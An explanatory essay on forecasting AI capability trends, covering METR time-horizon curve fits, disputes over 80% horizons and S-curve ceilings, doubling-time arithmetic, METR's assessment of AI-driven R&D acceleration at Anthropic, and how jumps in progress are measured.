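| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures forecasters, who use it for an AI that could automate coding. Reaching it from one month requires a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. These would take almost four years on the linear trend, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic trend.

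Each interval also assumes that its trend is correct. The linear and quadratic intervals for 125 years overlap by only nine months, so reporting only one leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

The tie in scores may be less informative than it looks. When the procedure hides one of an AI's results, the AI's other results still show how capable it is, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. A harder test would hide every result from the newest models and use each trend to predict them. Moss's comparison shows that all four trends are compatible with the data, which is enough for the main argument, but it doesn't show that they are equally trustworthy as forecasts.

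Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data added almost nothing. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one contributor finds such growth plausible because of a trend in the steepness of the models' success curves, but calls this trend noisy, says it became statistically significant across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5, and would rather extrapolate the horizon itself.

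Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best, and that the other shapes would do poorly. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer record, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. But including the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet creates a visible kink in the series, which no single smooth curve follows well.

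Moss prefers to leave out the early models. Kwa's suggestion would help if one process had driven progress since 2019, because a longer record makes curvature easier to detect. If the process changed in 2024, a smooth curve fitted to the whole record would forecast continuing acceleration even though the speed had changed only once. Moss considered a trend made of two straight lines but did not fit one.

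### The dispute over 80% reliability

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument starts from how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AIs as an average task 4.7 times as long.

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can then mean that the AI has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical horizon, or that it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks picked at random, which Moss calls the marginal horizon. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on the average task, but half of the tasks are 2 units of log-odds easier than average and half are 2 units harder. Its chance is 97% on the easy tasks and 35% on the hard ones, so it succeeds on 66% overall. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because a success rate can rise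 at most 20 points above 80% but can fall much further below it. The AI would succeed on 80% of random tasks only if they were shorter, so its marginal horizon is shorter than its typical horizon. At 50%, the success rate can rise as far as it can fall, and the two horizons are equal.

Kwa objected that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits each AI's curve to all the attempts on all the tasks of a given length. Moss conceded that METR's figure wasn't typical, but didn't accept that it was marginal either. For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, Kwa put METR's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, compared with about 110 minutes for Moss's typical version and 5 minutes for the marginal one.

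Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that nobody had timed. If someone guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, it will look unusually hard for a one-hour task. Moss's model treats such errors as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. This explanation is plausible and makes the factor of ten doubtful.

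The dispute matters less for dates than for levels. On the quadratic trend, using the marginal horizon delays the one-month crossing at 80% success by 11 months, from February 2028 to January 2029. On the linear trend, the delay is 20 months. Moss writes in the summary that the choice changes timelines by no more than about a year, but this is true only of the accelerating trends.

### An S-curve that had already turned

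In the same month, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed, whereas METR's paper had reported one far in the future.

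Much of the difference comes from how they measured error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared error in its logarithm. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137 minutes. Suppose a curve is too high by a factor of two for GPT-4 and by 10% for GPT-5. In minutes, the errors are 4 and 13.7, so the squared errors are 16 and 188, and the GPT-5 error counts nearly twelve times as much as the GPT-4 error. In base-2 logarithms, the squared errors are 1 and 0.019, so the GPT-4 error counts more than fifty times as much as the GPT-5 error.

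A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Those models span little more than a year, and over so short a period their horizons rise roughly in a straight line. An S-curve looks most like a straight line around its inflection point, so the best fit puts the inflection point in the middle of that period.

Horizon measurements are off by factors, not by about the same number of minutes at every horizon. An error of several hours is normal for Opus 4.6 but would be absurd for GPT-2, whose horizon is 2 seconds. Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon therefore suits these measurements much better than squared error in minutes.

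The paper's error table lists a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are not comparable, because Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimize mean squared error, while METR fitted its exponential to minimize a different quantity. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors were calculated on the same AI models used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

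Another row of their table shows how much the fitting criterion matters. They also built a larger model, described below, that contains the simple S-curve as a special case, so it could do at least as well if it were fitted to raw minutes. But they fitted it to the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks, and its error in minutes is 204, more than seven times that of the simple curve.

### Testing the ceiling

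The simple S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection date, 6 June 2025. Grok 4, released a month later, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That puts the curve at roughly 100 minutes on the inflection date and its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

The paper's own error figure gives an upper limit. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the squared errors add up to 411, so the curve cannot miss any one model by more than about 20 minutes. The curve was at 130 minutes or less when Grok 4 came out, and lower still in June, which puts the upper limit below 4.4 hours.

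METR had already published a higher horizon than that in December 2025, when it put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same collection of tasks, but Ge and colleagues' list does not include the model. One measurement would not settle the matter, because METR's collection had very few tasks of the relevant length. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 between one and four hours. Opus 4.5 also solved about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours but about half of those of four to 16 hours, an odd pattern that shows how much the estimate depends on a few tasks.

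The next models were further above the ceiling, so the simple S-curve was wrong within weeks of its publication. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, and even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, is too high for the S-curve. METR measured these two on its enlarged task collection, but the change of tasks can't explain the result, because its later estimate for Opus 4.5, 293 minutes, is almost the same as the original 289.

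Ge and colleagues did not present that curve as a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they put more weight on the larger model, which separates two sources of progress. One is the base model, which improves through more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which companies began to train for directly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The formula is:

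H = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base models levelled off, and growth will stop unless there is another breakthrough.

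Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. While all the curves are in their early phase, the product grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the number of curves. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, it stops contributing to the growth, and the growth rate drops. The product levels off after the last curve passes its inflection point.

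The theorem fits METR's record less well than it seems to. In a product of S-curves, the exponential growth rate can only fall, but METR's horizons began growing faster around 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning term is added to 1 and switches on only when reasoning models appear. A new technology can therefore raise the growth rate, but the curve can't be used to predict whether another one will come. Ge and colleagues say that this can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

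The larger model is also harder to test than the simple S-curve. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then separates from it quickly, so measurements before then give little evidence about which is right. Reasoning is at half its full strength at the inflection point, so once base ability has levelled off, the horizon can at most double from its June 2026 level. METR's November 2026 update, summarised by Newsroom America, reported exponential gains five months after the projected turn, which is evidence against a plateau on tasks that a program can check.

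Growth can slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it was a large part. Under this argument, the trend would still bend, as an S-curve does, but growth would then continue at a lower exponential rate. The argument's advantage over a fitted S-curve is that forecasters can check the proposed cause separately, by looking at how companies divide their computing budgets.

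### How far ahead a curve is useful

Moss's dates show roughly how quickly the linear (exponential) and quadratic (accelerating) trends separate. The quadratic trend reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, about two years after the last model in the data. The linear trend reaches it ten months, or 2.3 doublings, later, so in November 2027 it is lower by a factor of about five. By December 2029, when the quadratic trend reaches 125 years, the linear trend is at roughly ten months, about 150 times lower. Interpolating back to one year after the last model gives a gap of less than a factor of two, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a single recent measurement.

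The choice between the exponential and one of the accelerating curves matters little for forecasts about a year ahead. It matters a lot at two years, and at four it largely determines the forecast. S-curves are less reliable even at short range, because their estimated ceiling depends on a slight bend in the latest and noisiest data.

Errors in the human times affect the forecast date less than the shape of the curve does. Moss treated these times as exact and warned that all the intervals were therefore too narrow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the times and found that the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.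 At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that moves a crossing date by about five months, whereas replacing the linear trend with the quadratic moves the 125-year date by 31 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time itself.

All of Moss's curves also assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond METR's longest tasks, which is already doubtful for month-long tasks. The 125-year threshold is thousands of times longer than any task METR has tested, and the intervals don't account for the chance that the assumption is wrong.

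### Averaging over several curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can give each one a weight and combine them. With equal weights on Moss's linear and quadratic trends, the 95% interval for a 125-year horizon runs from about late 2028 to mid-2033. That is nearly five years, compared with a little over two for the linear trend alone. The wider interval makes overconfidence less likely because it includes uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

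Choosing the weights is difficult because the curves fit almost equally well. The simplest formula for turning leave-one-out scores into weights multiplies a curve's weight by e for each extra point. A curve that scores 6 points higher than another therefore gets about 400 times the weight, although Moss regards the same gap as a tie. If the forecaster sets the weights by judgment instead, the combined forecast mostly reflects what the forecaster already believed about acceleration, and readers can't tell that unless they see the weights.

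An average date can also be a poor summary. For the 125-year horizon, Moss's linear trend has a mean date of July 2032 and the quadratic trend has one of December 2029. Their average is about March 2031, which is before the linear trend's 95% interval begins in June 2031, so anyone who believes in steady exponential growth should think it too early. A reader who sees only "2031" can't tell that it combines two quite different views of progress.

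Another problem is that curves that level off may never cross the threshold. If the saturating trend gets a quarter of the weight, there is roughly a 25% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years, so the average crossing date doesn't exist. A forecaster can average only the cases that do cross, but the resulting date sounds much more certain than the full forecast. Reporting the probability of a crossing by 2030, 2035 and 2040 avoids this, because the cases without a crossing keep those probabilities below 100%.

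Averaging levels instead of dates requires choosing again between raw numbers and logarithms. At month 36 of the invented series, the three curves give 512, 10,200 and 38 hours. Their ordinary average is about 3,600 hours, nearly all of it from the quadratic's 10,200. With the same equal weights, averaging the logarithms gives about 590 hours, which is close to the exponential's 512 and about a sixth of the ordinary average.

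## Forecasting a rate of progress

A forecaster can avoid committing to a whole curve by forecasting only a speed, such as the doubling time over the next year. The exponential and the accelerating curves in the last section stay fairly close together for about a year, so a single speed describes them all reasonably well over that time. People also want to know the speed itself, because AI companies now use their own models to do AI research, and faster progress would be one sign that this is working.

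### Three ways to state a speed

If the doubling time D stays constant, the time horizon grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/D), with D in months. The factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, 8 for four months and 16 for three months. Cutting one month from the doubling time therefore increases yearly growth much more when the doubling time is already short.

Doubling times are also awkward to average, and they become infinite if progress stops. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months for 14 months and then every 3.5 months for another 14. It doubles twice and then four more times, so the doubling time over the whole 28 months is 4.7 months, whereas the average of 7 and 3.5 is 5.25.

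The yearly slope has neither problem. It is the amount gained per year, measured in doublings (12/D) or in points on an index. In the example, slopes of 1.7 and 3.4 doublings a year average to 2.6, which is correct, and a halt in progress is a slope of zero. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so a slope of 15 points a year is roughly equivalent to a four-month doubling time.

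A slope ratio compares two rates of progress. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives the example of an index that rises by 15 points a year and later by 30, for a ratio of 2. An index that sped up from 2 points a year to 4 would have the same ratio, so a company can double its speed and still be slower than its competitors.

None of the three gives a date unless the forecaster also knows the current level. A doubling time also hides differences between doublings, such as the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks.

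### The doubling time depends on the period

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025 and under five months for 2024 alone, though the 2024 estimate used only a handful of models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task collection in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which put the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for the 2025 models alone.

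The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. On the enlarged collection, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of about 4 minutes, GPT-4o (May 2024) 6 or 7 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 293 minutes. The horizon less than doubled in the first 14 months, then doubled more than five times in the next 18, or about once every three months. Using only the first and last models would give a doubling time of about five months.

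METR's fits use many more models than this, but the forecaster still has to choose where to start. A long period averages out the luck of individual models, but it may mix two different rates of progress. A short period reflects current conditions better, though it depends on fewer models. A forecaster who looks at the plot first may also be tempted to start the period just before a steep stretch, which makes progress look faster than it would with a start date chosen in advance.

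The right period depends partly on whether the speed changed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. If the speed did change, the seven-month figure averages a slower period and a faster one, and is a poor guide to next year unless the cause of the speed-up is about to end.

Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5 for two years and then returned to 7, the horizon would double nearly seven times in those two years instead of about three and a half. It would end up almost 11 times longer than it would otherwise have been, and every later threshold would arrive two years earlier.

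The rate of progress may also differ between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. The length of tasks that AIs could complete inside the company with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would lower the measured growth. But the comparison is a good reason to look for evidence from office work before applying METR's doubling time to it.

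### How an error in the speed moves a date

If the doubling time is constant, the waiting time for a threshold is:

months = D × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings. The predicted date is May 2027 if the doubling time is four months (15 months in total), or spring 2028 if it is seven (27 months).

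Misjudging the current horizon by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, here four months or seven, however distant the threshold. An error in the doubling time costs more the further away the threshold is:

| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.7 | 7 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| 167 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months | 11 months |
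| 125 years of work | 14.4 | 57 months | 100 months | 43 months |

Errors in the speed therefore matter most for distant thresholds. For near thresholds, errors in the level can matter just as much, because they can be much larger than a factor of two. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, that range shifts the date of the one-month horizon by about 15 months, more than the 11-month gap between the dates the two doubling times give.

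Some errors in METR's task times affect forecasts less. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the AIs' horizons by 28% to 47%. At a four-month doubling time, this brings every threshold forward by only one and a half to two months. No variation of the same analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but an error of that size would shift the one-month horizon by about six weeks and the 125-year horizon by nearly six months.

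### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure a slope ratio is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models.

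The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the scatter of the models around the fitted lines. The interval doesn't allow for the possibility that the index is a poor measure or that METR fitted the wrong kind of line. Thomas notes that the estimate varies by more than its interval when the method changes.

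A slope ratio divides the recent rate of progress by the earlier one, so it depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic's fit to eight of its leading models, up to Opus 4.6, gave 13.6 points a year. If the two figures are on the same scale, using Anthropic's baseline raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 with no change in recent progress.

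#### The effect of the unreleased models

Anthropic had earlier published a ratio of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained the difference by saying that it had added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that they finished training between July and October 2026.

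If the earlier speed was 15 points a year, an increase from 1.7 to 1.9 times that speed adds only 3 points over a year. A few models at the end of a short series can easily make that difference, because each one strongly affects the slope.

Including internal models makes sense if the forecast is about the speed of progress inside the company, since a company's best model is often one the public can't use. But the dates then need care, because the public sees a model some time after its training ends. If a chart dates public models by their release and internal models by the end of training, the newest points move to the left, and the line becomes steeper even if progress hasn't sped up.

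Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models also rule out a rival description of the data, in which Anthropic made one large jump and then continued at its old speed. The evidence for that description is that Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, 5.8 points above its earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, which came out later but belongs to the smaller Opus family, was only 1.0 point above it.

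A jump combined with a smaller speed-up is harder to rule out. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and judged that this matched the data quite well.

The difference affects forecasts beyond the first year. If the earlier speed was 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 gives a gain of 28.5 points in the first year, and a jump of 5.8 points with a ratio of 1.5 gives 28.3. In the second year, the ratio of 1.9 gives another 28.5 points, but the ratio of 1.5 gives only 22.5 because the jump doesn't happen again.

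#### Reasons the figure may be too high or too low

METR gives two main reasons why 1.9 could exaggerate the speed-up. The index consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

Infobae also reports that METR's figure could be too low because progress may speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. This is really a reason to expect a higher ratio next year, and it depends on what caused the speed-up so far. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

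### What caused the speed-up at Anthropic

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees may not speed up the company.

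Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the speed of progress to the speed-up of researchers. She uses effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms. If effective compute is the product of the two, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose each contributed half of the growth before AI helped. To double the total growth rate while computing power grows as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

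Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the sense that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling this speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work.

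This is close to the employees' answer of 12, but the agreement depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and experiment compute 0.3, tripling the speed would take a little under five times the labour. The argument also isn't evidence that AI caused the speed-up, because it assumes it did. It does show that doubling overall progress would require a much larger change in how fast researchers work.

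In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. On Epoch AI's index, the industry's progress sped up in 2024 because of OpenAI, which was then introducing reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor of two, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale training in reasoning, a year later.

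METR partly agrees with this, as it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. The two explanations differ about 2026 and lead to different forecasts. Reasoning training could raise the speed of progress once and leave it there, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep raising it. OpenAI's progress is a possible test, because its staff also use capable coding agents. If such agents are enough to double the speed of progress, OpenAI should show a second speed-up of its own.

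Outsiders can check the speed of progress much better than its cause. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's change of speed is visible in the public index, without the AECI or any internal model. But Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the continuing speed-up to AI, so for now readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

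Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

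### Speed as a trigger for safety measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of AI progress from before AI contributed much to AI research. One reason for such a threshold is that AI can speed up research a lot before it can do research alone. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but objected that the argument did not account for substantial acceleration short of full automation.

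Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling that plausibly comes from AI.

In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though METR agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also said that the public version of that August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

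An estimated ratio of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't establish whether the true ratio has reached 2. A cautious company would act once a ratio of 2 became reasonably likely, while a reluctant one could wait until the whole interval was above 2, which might take years of data. The word "expects" in the policy favours the cautious reading, but the policy doesn't specify how likely a ratio of 2 must be.

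The baseline is also debatable. If nostalgebraist is right about the two companies, OpenAI was already progressing at its higher speed before AI contributed much to research. Under the same rule, that higher speed would be OpenAI's baseline, and the company would have to double it to reach the threshold. Two companies could then be improving at the same speed, with one above the threshold and the other below it.

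A threshold on speed also tends to give a late warning. Suppose a company's rate of progress rises from 15 points a year to 29. After three months, its best model is only 3.5 points above the old trend, less than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview alone exceeded Anthropic's trend. Nobody could yet tell from the scores whether the company had sped up or had produced one unusually good model.

Direct evidence about research can help before any change appears in the trend. In September 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One of the five tests was a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Estimating a company's research speed from a model's score on such tests requires further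 assumptions.

### Asking forecasters about a threefold speed-up

Before any of these measurements were made, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) to predict a slope ratio. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The growth between an older and a newer model is how many times as much computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer one using the algorithms of their time. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

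Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in all. For the same growth to happen in two years, compute would have to grow a thousandfold each year. A "threefold" speed-up therefore means three tenfold increases a year instead of one, not thirtyfold growth a year.

The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely source of a speed-up, and that much faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely.

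METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, and the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, so the two groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will be able to do such projects. Many forecasters already expected AI to beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench by 2027, so they would have learned little from that result.

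The baseline was also ambiguous here. METR informally described the event as making as much progress each year as in the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. If progress sped up in 2024, progress over those three years was faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, so tripling it is a harder target. METR saw signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently. The ratio of 1.9 at Anthropic doesn't answer the survey's question, because it covers one company and uses a different measure and a much later baseline.

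The two groups would still have disagreed widely about the consequences of a speed-up if they had agreed on its size. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold speed-up, but the gap remained. Most experts thought a threefold speed-up implied artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

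## Sorting progress into types

A progress type, such as "progress is speeding up", is easier for people outside the field to understand than a slope ratio of 1.9. But it works as a forecasting target only if two people with the same data have to pick the same type.

### Definitions that data can test

Suppose a score y rises by b points a year until some date, and let t be the number of years since then. From that date on, the score might follow

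y = a + J + (b + c)t

where a is the level that the old trend had reached. J is a one-off jump and c is a lasting change of slope. Progress is steady if J and c are both zero, accelerating if c is positive, slowing if c is negative, and sudden if J is large. A series can be sudden and accelerating at once.

Real estimates are almost never exactly zero, so the forecaster needs cutoffs. A forecaster might call progress steady when the slope ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, and sudden when a single model is at least a year ahead of the trend. The forecaster also has to decide whether just the estimate or its whole interval must pass the cutoff. If the ratio is 1.4 with an interval from 0.9 to 2.2, progress is accelerating if only the estimate has to pass, and undecided if the whole interval does.

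A jump can look like a change of slope for a year or so, as with Anthropic's models. The table uses the example of an index that has been rising by 10 points a year. It shows how far the index gets above its old trend after a jump of 5 points, and after a change of slope to 15 points a year.

| Time since the change | Jump of 5 points | Slope of 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 months | 5 | 2.5 |
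| 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 5 years | 5 | 25 |

In spring 2026, observers had trouble telling whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap for the whole industry or only for Anthropic. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd guessed that the two indices weighted skills differently. A commenter replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, but one converted them to allow comparison with other companies. If so, Mythos may have been a leap for Anthropic because the company had been behind the rest of the industry.

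Todd's possible explanations imply different types of progress. If Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up, progress was steady. An unusually large training run would produce a jump, because the company couldn't keep increasing its computing power that quickly. Progress would accelerate if models were learning general skills that help with tasks of any length, or if AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the fluke and the large training run most plausible but could not rule out the others based on one model.

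### Measuring a jump in years

A jump of 5 points means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. The method in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses jumps in years of earlier progress instead:

size = (new record − last record) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a record that stood at 600 units five years ago had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. Because the waiting time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's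 worth of progress doesn't count as a discontinuity.

Measuring jumps in years ahead of the trend makes very different technologies comparable. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, which the researchers picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one substantial discontinuity. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of more than ten years. The neural network AlexNet did not produce a jump of that size in image recognition in 2012 either, though that comparison covered only two earlier years of competition results.

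The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped at least ten years ahead of trend eleven times if earlier growth is modeled as linear or exponential, and never if it is modeled as hyperbolic. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in warship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

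Some inventions cause both a jump and a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new superconductor put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of its trend, and progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. AI Impacts counts a single unexpected record as a jump and starts a new, faster trend only after a second one in a row. This rule stops one odd result from changing the forecast, but it also means that forecasters recognise a real acceleration late.

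The choice of metric can also make steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, often with an abrupt rise in between. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model earns a point only if it gets all ten digits of a sum right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises in even steps from 50% to 100%, its chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and then 100%. Accuracy per digit and accuracy per answer are both correct measures of this progress, and someone who needs correct sums has good reason to look at the second.

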